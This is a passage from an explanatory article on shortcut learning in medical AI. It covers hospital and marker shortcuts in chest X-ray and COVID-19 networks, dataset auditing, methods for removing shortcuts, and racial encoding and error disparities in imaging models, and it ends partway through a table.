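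Foundation models may also help people build better transparent models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses an opaque model to identify important interactions, then supplies them to an additive model. With four interactions chosen this way, an EBM ranked above a standard version of boosted trees on a collection of regression datasets. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which the foundation model directly produces the curves of a GAM.

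### Whether deleting a term is safe

Caruana advises against the simplest fix, which is to remove asthma from the data and retrain. Features that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could then pick up part of its effect, making the error harder to spot. Deleting the asthma term after training avoids this, because the other curves don't change.

However, those curves may already contain part of the signal. Suppose every asthma patient in a dataset, and nobody else, had wheezing on record. The data would determine only the sum of the two scores. If the sum were −0.4, the model might give −0.2 to each, −0.4 to asthma and 0 to wheezing, or +0.3 to asthma and −0.7 to wheezing. All three versions would make the same predictions. Deleting the asthma term would leave these patients with a score of −0.2 in the first version, 0 in the second and −0.7 in the third. In the third, the asthma curve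 would look medically sensible, but deleting it would make the model more dangerous by lowering these patients' predicted risk further.

Real features overlap less than this, but the pneumonia model has a milder form of the problem. Chronic lung disease also lowers its predicted risk, so a patient with both conditions would keep part of the reduction after a doctor deleted the asthma term. The doctor would also need to edit any pair term that involved asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations and would change if the model were retrained with features added or removed.

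*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents an editing tool that helps with this. When a user selects part of a curve, the tool compares the affected patients with everyone else and lists the features on which they differ most. Working with a physician, the researchers used the tool to delete the asthma term from a pneumonia model and to raise the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones. The second edit affected 28 of 5,000 patients, and the tool showed that a disproportionate number of them were women. Accuracy fell by 0.0004.

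That figure can't show whether the edit was right. The patients used to check the model had received the same care as the rest, so a correct repair can lower accuracy just as a mistake can. The correct asthma score can't be determined from the data either. Setting it to zero gives asthma patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this conservative because these patients' true risk without treatment may be higher. They want further experiments, but a hospital could not ethically withhold treatment from asthma patients to measure that risk.

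Weld and Bansal suggest recording whether each patient had recently seen a lung specialist, and then retraining the model. They expect that asthma by itself would then raise the predicted risk. The new feature could account for the care that patients received before they reached hospital, but not for intensive care after admission, which may have contributed more to their survival. Intensive care can't be added as a feature because it happens after the admission decision that the model is supposed to inform.

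People also disagree about what needs editing. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought applicants should not get lower scores for having no debt. Another participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns, considering this more objective than changing a curve by hand.

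## Chest X-ray networks that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Caruana's pneumonia model had 46 named features, so doctors could look up its score for asthma. A network that reads X-rays works from pixels and has no such list. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well such networks work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network.

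They trained one convolutional network to find signs of pneumonia in the NIH images, another in the Mount Sinai images and a third in both sets together. Each had about 7 million parameters. None of the training images for this task came from Indiana, so the Indiana images served as an external test of each network. The table shows the AUCs, all measured on held-back images.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
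|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The pooled AUC overstated how well it performed at either hospital.

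With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled set. At the same sensitivity, the rate was 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at both NIH and Indiana.

### Why the hospital alone scores 0.86

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A program could therefore ignore the image and give every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient. Its AUC can be calculated from the published counts. Mount Sinai had 14,515 positive images and NIH had 1,353, so Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the positives but only 20.1% of the 138,648 negatives.

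The program's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly drawn positive image a higher risk than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counted as half. The chance that the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH is 0.915 × 0.799, or 0.731, and the program ranks all these pairs correctly. The chance of the reverse is 0.085 × 0.201, or 0.017, and it ranks all these pairs wrongly. In the remaining 0.252 of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and the program gives them the same risk, so these ties add 0.126. The total is 0.731 + 0.126, or about 0.857. When Zech and colleagues ran such a program on their test images, its AUC was 0.861.

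The same arithmetic accounts for the network's AUC of 0.931. A network could rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and use signs of disease only to rank images from the same hospital. It would get all of the 0.731 right, along with 80.5% of the pairs within Mount Sinai and 73.3% of the pairs within NIH, for an AUC of 0.929. This doesn't prove that the network ranked images this way, but it means the pooled score is no evidence that the network was better at finding pneumonia than it was within each hospital.

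Part of the difference in pneumonia rates was real, because most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Another part came from the labelling software, which counted a Mount Sinai case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Either way, the hospital helps predict the label, and a doctor on a ward where a third of patients have pneumonia should also be quicker to suspect it. But the doctor already knows which hospital they are in, so they learn nothing new when a network infers it from the X-ray.

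### How a network can tell hospitals apart

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 95.6% of Indiana images.

They then made activation maps to see which parts of an image identified the hospital. The network's last convolutional layer divides an image into a grid of seven by seven cells, and the output depends on a weighted sum over all of them. Applying the same weights to a single cell gives the probability that the network would assign to each hospital from that cell alone. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The strongest evidence was often in a corner, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side, but most of the image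 was enough without the token. The researchers suspect that the network detected differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images, but they couldn't identify all of these differences.

A network trained for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting it.

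These findings show that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital, but not that it did. To test whether it did, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of its patients had pneumonia. The third column below gives the AUC from knowing only the hospital, calculated as above.

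| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on images from the same two hospitals, but this gain disappeared on images from Indiana. When pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same. The researchers changed only these rates, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence than the maps do that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less clear that the shortcut made them worse at recognising pneumonia itself. The Indiana scores fell as the imbalance grew, but Indiana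 had only 39 positive images, and each score there is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction.

### COVID-19 detectors

NIH and Mount Sinai each had patients with and without pneumonia, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on datasets in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Recognising the source is enough to classify every image in such a dataset correctly, with an AUC of 1. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind to find out what the networks learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020).

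Their positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. Their negative images were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues used. They also built a second dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all published by one research team. This dataset should have been safer, but its negatives still came from one hospital and its positives from several, and the two collections dated from different periods.

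Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-back images from the same sources. On the Spanish images they lost half their predictive performance, which presumably means half their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset.

A fall like this can have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Large networks might be especially prone to picking up accidental patterns, so the researchers trained a smaller network and a logistic regression on ready-made image features, but the gap did not shrink. Training the network to predict COVID-19 alone, instead of 15 conditions at once, made no difference either. The task might also have changed between the datasets, because authors tend to publish X-rays that show the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish patients counted as positive because of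 a laboratory test and might have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained even when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a larger gap with different data. Their network separated German COVID-19 patients from American patients with other kinds of pneumonia with an AUC of 1.00, but it scored 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from new sources. When both groups came from the Valencia region, the scores were 0.96 and 0.63. They had cropped every image to the area around the lungs before training, so markers in the corners can't be the whole explanation. They also point out that in many earlier studies the images without COVID-19 came from children aged one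 to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could score well by measuring chest size.

### Finding candidate shortcuts with saliency maps

The external test showed that something was wrong, but not what the networks were using. DeGrave and colleagues looked for candidates with saliency maps, made by a method called Expected Gradients. It compares the patient's X-ray, x, with a baseline image, x′, which in this study was a COVID-negative X-ray from the training data. The method blends the baseline gradually into the patient's image and measures, along the way, how sensitive the network's output f is to each pixel. The score for pixel i is

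φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the patient's image). As an invented example, a corner pixel might have a brightness of 0.9 in the patient's image and 0.1 in the baseline. If the log-odds of COVID-19 rise by an average of 2 per unit of that pixel's brightness, its score is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. The method repeats this with many baselines and averages the results. In theory, the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for this patient and the average output for the baselines.

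The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should if the network had learned about the disease. They also often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, which differed in style between the positive and negative sources, and the arrows that authors had drawn on published figures. Other highlighted areas included the image's edges, the outline of the heart and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally use to look for COVID-19.

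An arrow is easy to recognise as a shortcut, but a bright diaphragm is more ambiguous because the map doesn't show what the network used it for. DeGrave and colleagues think it reflects how patients stood in front of the machine. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used another common method, Grad-CAM, to check whether further training had stopped their network from using shortcuts, but the results were inconclusive. Researchers can test whether saliency maps reliably reveal shortcuts in controlled experiments, where they plant the shortcut themselves and so know what the map should reveal.

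### Generating counterfactual X-rays

The second method produced counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for a negative X-ray to look like a positive one. DeGrave and colleagues used CycleGAN, a system of four networks trained together. One network, G, turns negative images into positive-looking ones, and another, F, does the reverse. The other two are discriminators, one for each class, which learn to distinguish real images from generated ones. G and F improve by producing images that the discriminators classify as real.

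Without a further constraint, G could replace one patient's chest with another's. Training therefore penalises the difference between X and F(G(X)), which is the original image converted to the other class and back. This encourages G to keep most of the image and change only what separates the classes.

The lungs became cloudier in images changed from negative to positive, which matches what radiologists look for. This is evidence that networks can learn real signs of COVID-19 from such data. But the image generators, G and F, also added and removed side markers and other annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

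These changes show how the two sets of images differ, but a diagnostic network might ignore some of the differences. The researchers therefore gave the generated images to their COVID-19 networks, which reliably assigned them to the new class, so the changes must have included features the networks used. Because the generated images combined the changes, this test couldn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the cloudier lungs.

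### Confirming a shortcut by changing the image

DeGrave and colleagues edited a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray by hand, swapping only the side markers and leaving the lungs unchanged. The network's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. That rise multiplied the predicted odds by about a million.

Any edit to an image might change a network's output, so the researchers compared the marker swap with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size between the images. No random swap lowered the output for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the output for the negative image by more.

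They tested the shoulders in a similar way. The shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the picture in positive images and sat slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulder region of a negative image to the top corners raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

Random patches are an imperfect comparison because most parts of an X-ray are smooth, whereas a marker has sharp, bright edges. A network might therefore react to any sharp object in that place. A marker from another image of the same class would have been a stricter control. But the two marker swaps moved the outputs in opposite directions, each towards the class the new marker came from, and a general reaction to sharp edges wouldn't explain that. The detailed figures also come from a few edited images. They show that the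 networks could respond very strongly to markers and positioning, but they don't show how much of the networks' overall accuracy depended on each.

### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

The external tests worked here because the new hospitals used different markers, but they would have missed any shortcut that the hospitals shared. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If men made up more of the positive cases in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass an external test. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in both of their datasets.

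Half of the networks' performance disappeared on external images, and shortcuts probably account for part of the rest. The researchers therefore conclude that only a minority came from real signs of COVID-19, though they did not measure that share directly. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspect something similar in their own results, because a network trained on Spanish COVID-19 patients identified 88% of those from Arkansas, while one trained on German patients identified 68%.

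Some shortcuts exist almost everywhere because they come from medical practice. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a network would pass tests at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but could miss new emergency patients who have no tube yet. Like the asthma patients' lower death rate, the tube results from care already given.

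DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanations of a network before they use it. Their study supports requiring external tests and image edits as well. The external test revealed the failure, the maps and generated images suggested reasons for it, and the edits confirmed two of them. Without the edits, the network's reliance on the markers would have remained a plausible guess.

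### Auditing the data before training

All of these checks need a trained network. G-AUDIT, a tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for likely shortcuts in the data before a network is trained. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in a journal in July 2026. The primary paper, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), builds on an earlier method for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023).

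The tool gives two scores to every recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age, the scanner or the year. The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, measured as entropy, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. The pneumonia data give a sense of scale. From Zech and colleagues' counts, the uncertainty about whether a pooled NIH or Mount Sinai image is positive is 0.477 bits. Knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.323 bits, so the hospital removes about a third of the uncertainty. (G-AUDIT also corrects for the number of categories, which this calculation leaves out.)

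The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image, because an attribute with high utility is harmless if the network can't find it. The tool trains a network to predict the attribute, then calculates the mutual information between its predictions for unseen images and the true values. The hospital in the pneumonia study would score close to the maximum, since a network recognised it in over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

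When a disease changes the image and is more common at one clinic, a network could guess the clinic by recognising the disease. A clinic that sees most of the cancers, for example, would appear detectable even if its photographs had nothing else in common. G-AUDIT avoids this by training one predictor on the malignant images and another on the benign ones. It does not split the data when the inputs are causes of the label, as when vital signs help determine whether a patient dies, because the split can create false associations. Among patients who died, for example, those without an injury are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in general.

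Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, excluding any with missing attributes. These are some of the scores.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size were the greatest risks, ahead of anything about the patient. The researchers had resized every image to the same size, so the network must have inferred the original height from other traces, probably those of the camera or the clinic. ICT&health describes such images as coming from two clinics, one for high-risk patients and one for general dermatology. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly put rulers in its photographs.

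A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so the researchers also estimated how much damage such an attribute could do. They added an artificial mark that a network could always detect, and varied how well it predicted the label during training. They then tested the network on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong answer. When the mark's utility matched that of the year or the image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their relationship to the label rarely reverses completely. Some attributes of intensive-care records could do similar damage. Many of the most detectable attributes in those records were missing values, like the unmeasured blood tests in Caruana's data.

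The audit can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate sign of disease, because both have high utility and high detectability, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide. The audit also works only for attributes that somebody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues say that it would have found the chest tubes automatically, but only if the dataset records which images contain a tube. The published audit of the skin images has no entry for rulers, so it could not have identified them directly, though a suspicious image height could lead someone to look through one clinic's photographs and notice them.

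### Tracing an annotation to attention heads

Other researchers have looked for shortcuts inside the network. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied vision transformers, a newer type of image network. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, 196 in this case, and moves information between them through components called attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the patches, and patches with larger weights contribute more to its output.

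On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, one of the 144 attention heads in a widely used vision transformer put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch of that text, about 68 times what the patch would get if all patches were weighted equally. In 123 of 200 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the head weighted that corner more than twice as heavily as the centre of the image. When the researchers used software to paint over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's weight on the lungs rose by 52% on average in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the other 77. They found similar heads in two other vision transformers, and the original head behaved the same way on NIH images.

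They then switched the head off in a version of the model that other developers had trained to diagnose chest conditions. If the diagnoses depended on the corner text, switching it off should have changed them mostly in the images where the head responded to text. It changed 4.9% of the diagnoses for those images and 5.2% for the others. Switching off three suspicious heads together changed 9.8% and 11.7% respectively.

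Removing three heads had no specific effect, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that this is because many other parts of the network carry the same information. They describe the result as a shortcut that tests of a network's outputs can't detect, but it is equally consistent with a network that hardly uses the corner text. Painting over the corner showed what the head responds to, but they report no test of whether doing so changed the diagnosis. They found the head in a model trained on everyday photographs and never on X-rays, so its response to corner text can't have come from learning to diagnose. The response persisted after they trained the whole model on X-rays, though they used only 200.

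Swapping the text between X-ray images and recording the diagnosis would help to show whether a network relies on that text. DeGrave and colleagues used this test, which examines only outputs, to find a shortcut in the COVID-19 networks without knowing which components were responsible.

### Removing a known shortcut

Once researchers have identified a shortcut, they can try to train a network that doesn't use it. Müller and Berens (2026) compared ways of doing this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. One of their tasks was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They selected training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases, then tested the networks on the original test set and on one with the association reversed.

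The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which shows the network the rare 5% more often, until sex no longer predicts the disease. Adversarial training adds a second classifier, trained to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal features, and adjusts those features to make the classifier fail. The remaining methods divide the features into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalise any statistical connection between the two. Distance correlation measures this connection by comparing the distances between patients in each part, MINE by training an extra network to estimate the mutual information, and MMD by comparing the overall distributions of the two parts.

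| Method | AUC, original test | AUC, association reversed | Accuracy of predicting sex from the disease features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
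| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |

Without a remedy, the network did worse than guessing on the reversed test. Rebalancing recovered nearly all of the loss, and the best of the more elaborate methods added only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The more elaborate methods did remove more of the information about sex, which can be guessed with 50% accuracy by chance. They helped more on a second task, finding deposits called drusen in eye scans, where the shortcut was an artificial distortion of the image. Rebalancing reached 0.90 on the reversed test for this task, and adding distance correlation raised this to 0.98.

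Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. Another, more basic reason may be that matching the distributions of two sets of features does not make the sets independent. For example, a copy of a set of features has the same distribution as the original but depends on it completely.

Rebalancing needs some cases that contradict the shortcut. Zech and colleagues could equalise the pneumonia rates because both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia, and the network then did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, no positive image came from NIH and no negative image came from the online collection, so there were no contradicting cases to show the network more often. Because the source determines the diagnosis in that dataset, penalising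 information about the source wouldn't help either, and researchers would have to collect better data.

Real data usually contain several shortcuts. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, linked pleural effusion to both sex and age in the training images. When they reversed both associations, a network with no correction was right 42.6% of the time. An earlier method that removes one shortcut at a time reached 51.0%, and their new method, which removes several together, reached 70.4%. Rebalancing the data for both shortcuts did about as well, at 70.3%, but in a similar experiment with brain scans it more than tripled the amount of training data.

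All these methods require someone to name the shortcut in advance and label it in the training images. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit from 2026, can repeat the same checks after a repair, but it too checks only for the attributes that users supply. A network may switch to a shortcut that nobody has listed. Dartmouth Health describes a study of knee X-rays in which researchers tried to stop networks from using differences between X-ray machines and clinical sites, but had little success because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead.

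## Patient race in medical image models and clinical language models

Networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images, and nobody has fully explained how. When networks recognised the hospital in an X-ray, people could find some of the clues they used, such as the metal tokens in the corners. Radiologists generally believe that recognising race from these images is almost impossible for a person. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race as the label. They treat race as a social category and warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry.

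The chest X-rays came from three large collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and one from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta (90,518). Networks tested on held-back patients from the collection they were trained on identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. On the other two collections, the AUCs were between 0.955 and 0.983, so the networks can't have relied mainly on one hospital's practices. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 at two new sites), 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

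The researchers then looked for a simple cause. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together reached 0.65. Bone density differs somewhat between groups on average, so the researchers capped the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, at 60% of full intensity. Networks trained on these images still predicted race with an AUC of about 0.95.

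A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases fits this pattern less well, scoring only 0.75. Equalising the distribution may also have left fewer patients to train on, so it's hard to say how much of the drop came from the change in disease distribution.

### Filtering and cropping the X-rays

An image's low frequencies carry its broad shapes, and its high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on images that kept only one or the other. The networks given low frequencies did well until the images were visibly very blurred, and those given high frequencies did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the results were better than chance.

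Cropping did not isolate the cause either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid. Blacking out any one cell left the AUC for identifying white patients at 0.90 or 0.91. A network given only one cell scored 0.87 or 0.88 for any cell in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Gichoya and colleagues describe a single cell as usually almost as good as the whole image, which is fair for the top row but overstates the results for the bottom one. Covering the areas highlighted by saliency maps lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

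Information about race therefore seems to be repeated across much of the image, and saliency maps work poorly here because no single area is necessary. Later work has suggested some sources of this information. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites findings that a histogram of an image's grey levels, which contains no information about shapes, is enough to identify race, and that the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam contributes a lot. *RadDiff* (2026), which generates verbal descriptions of how two sets of scans differ, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports much weaker race prediction that did not carry over well to another institution. Gichoya and colleagues could rule out only the confounders that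 somebody had recorded, so a mixture of small differences in how staff take images could still explain their results.

### Encoding, use and harm

Gichoya and colleagues consider the ability of models to identify a patient's race from medical images an enormous risk, because a network could misdiagnose Black patients and a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice. But their study did not measure any new disparity in diagnosis.

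| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model encodes race | A small classifier can predict race from the model's internal activity, for patients it has not seen |
| The model uses race | The output changes when researchers change or remove the information about race and leave the rest alone |
| The use harms a group | The group suffers more errors of a costly kind, and the excess shrinks when the model stops using race |

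Researchers freeze the diagnostic network so that it can't learn further, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict race from the network's internal features. A successful probe is only weak evidence that the network uses race in its diagnoses. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* found that networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, a task that doesn't require recognizing race in X-rays. The paper concluded that the diagnostic networks used race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

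*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* focuses on sick patients whom a model classifies as healthy, because they may go untreated. A false alarm can also cause harm, such as an unnecessary scan, but a radiologist will often catch it.

### Whether stronger encoding goes with larger disparities

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the settings. They used probes to measure how strongly each network encoded age, sex and race, and compared this with the difference in error rates between groups. The errors they counted were missed cases for three diseases and, for the label "no finding" (a clear X-ray), sick patients whom the network called healthy.

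Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger disparities. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes this kind of correlation as a general test for shortcuts. The correlation is weaker evidence than removing the attribute from one network, because the networks also differed in how they were trained, and a training method could weaken the encoding and reduce the disparity without one causing the other.

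Several corrections worked well in the hospital that supplied the data. An ordinary network for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points in missed cases between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Adversarial training, described in the previous section, closed this gap with little loss of AUC. So did GroupDRO, which gives more weight during training to whichever group has the worst results. There was a cost for "no finding", where networks with more equal errors had less equal calibration. (A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk turn out to be ill.)

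The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but the fairer ones weren't reliably fairer elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between the disparity in Boston and the disparity elsewhere was negative in five and weak in another three. An uncorrected network can also lose its fairness at a new hospital. One trained at Stanford to recognise clear X-rays erred almost equally often for men and women there. In Boston, the rate at which it classified sick patients as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

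A developer usually can't test a network at every hospital that might use it, so Yang and colleagues studied how to choose one using only the original data. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller disparities at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest disparity on the original data. Adversarial training, which removes demographic information, did best on average. There is less evidence for race than for age and sex because only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race.

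### Disparities that come from a shared threshold

A network can have different error rates for two groups even if it reads their X-rays equally well. As an invented example, suppose a network flags every patient who scores 5 or more, and each patient in group B scores two points higher than the corresponding patient in group A.

| | Healthy patients' scores | Sick patients' scores | AUC | Healthy patients flagged | Sick patients missed |
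|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 8 | 0.89 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Group B | 3, 5, 7 | 6, 8, 10 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The network ranks patients equally well within each group, but group A has more missed disease and group B has more false alarms. A higher threshold for group B would remove the difference without retraining.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found that real models behave much like this. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine publicly available image networks. In the Boston data, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but 107 had a significant difference in false alarms, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease. In the Stanford data, 54 classifiers had a significant difference in false alarms, with a median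 difference of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases.

When the researchers pooled the hospitals, the median difference in false alarms rose to 21 per 100, and 40 classifiers now had a significant difference in AUC. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so some of the apparent racial difference was a difference between hospitals.

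The pattern within hospitals stayed the same for networks trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and even for a network whose weights were still random. The difference therefore seems unlikely to come from something particular networks learned about race. The finding about AUC is less certain, since in the Boston data a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test a correction. Separate thresholds would also mean openly treating patients differently by race.

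### Removing race from a network's features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding, use and disparity on the same networks. They took the features that a frozen network computes from each X-ray and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from race:

X̃ = X − X̂(a)

Here X is the list of features, a is the attribute and X̂(a) is the prediction. For example, if a feature averages 3 for Black patients and 1 for white patients, the subtraction essentially removes the difference of 2. They then trained a new linear classifier on the remaining features and recorded how much its AUC fell. They did this for 24 attributes, ten X-ray findings and six networks.

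| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the features | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

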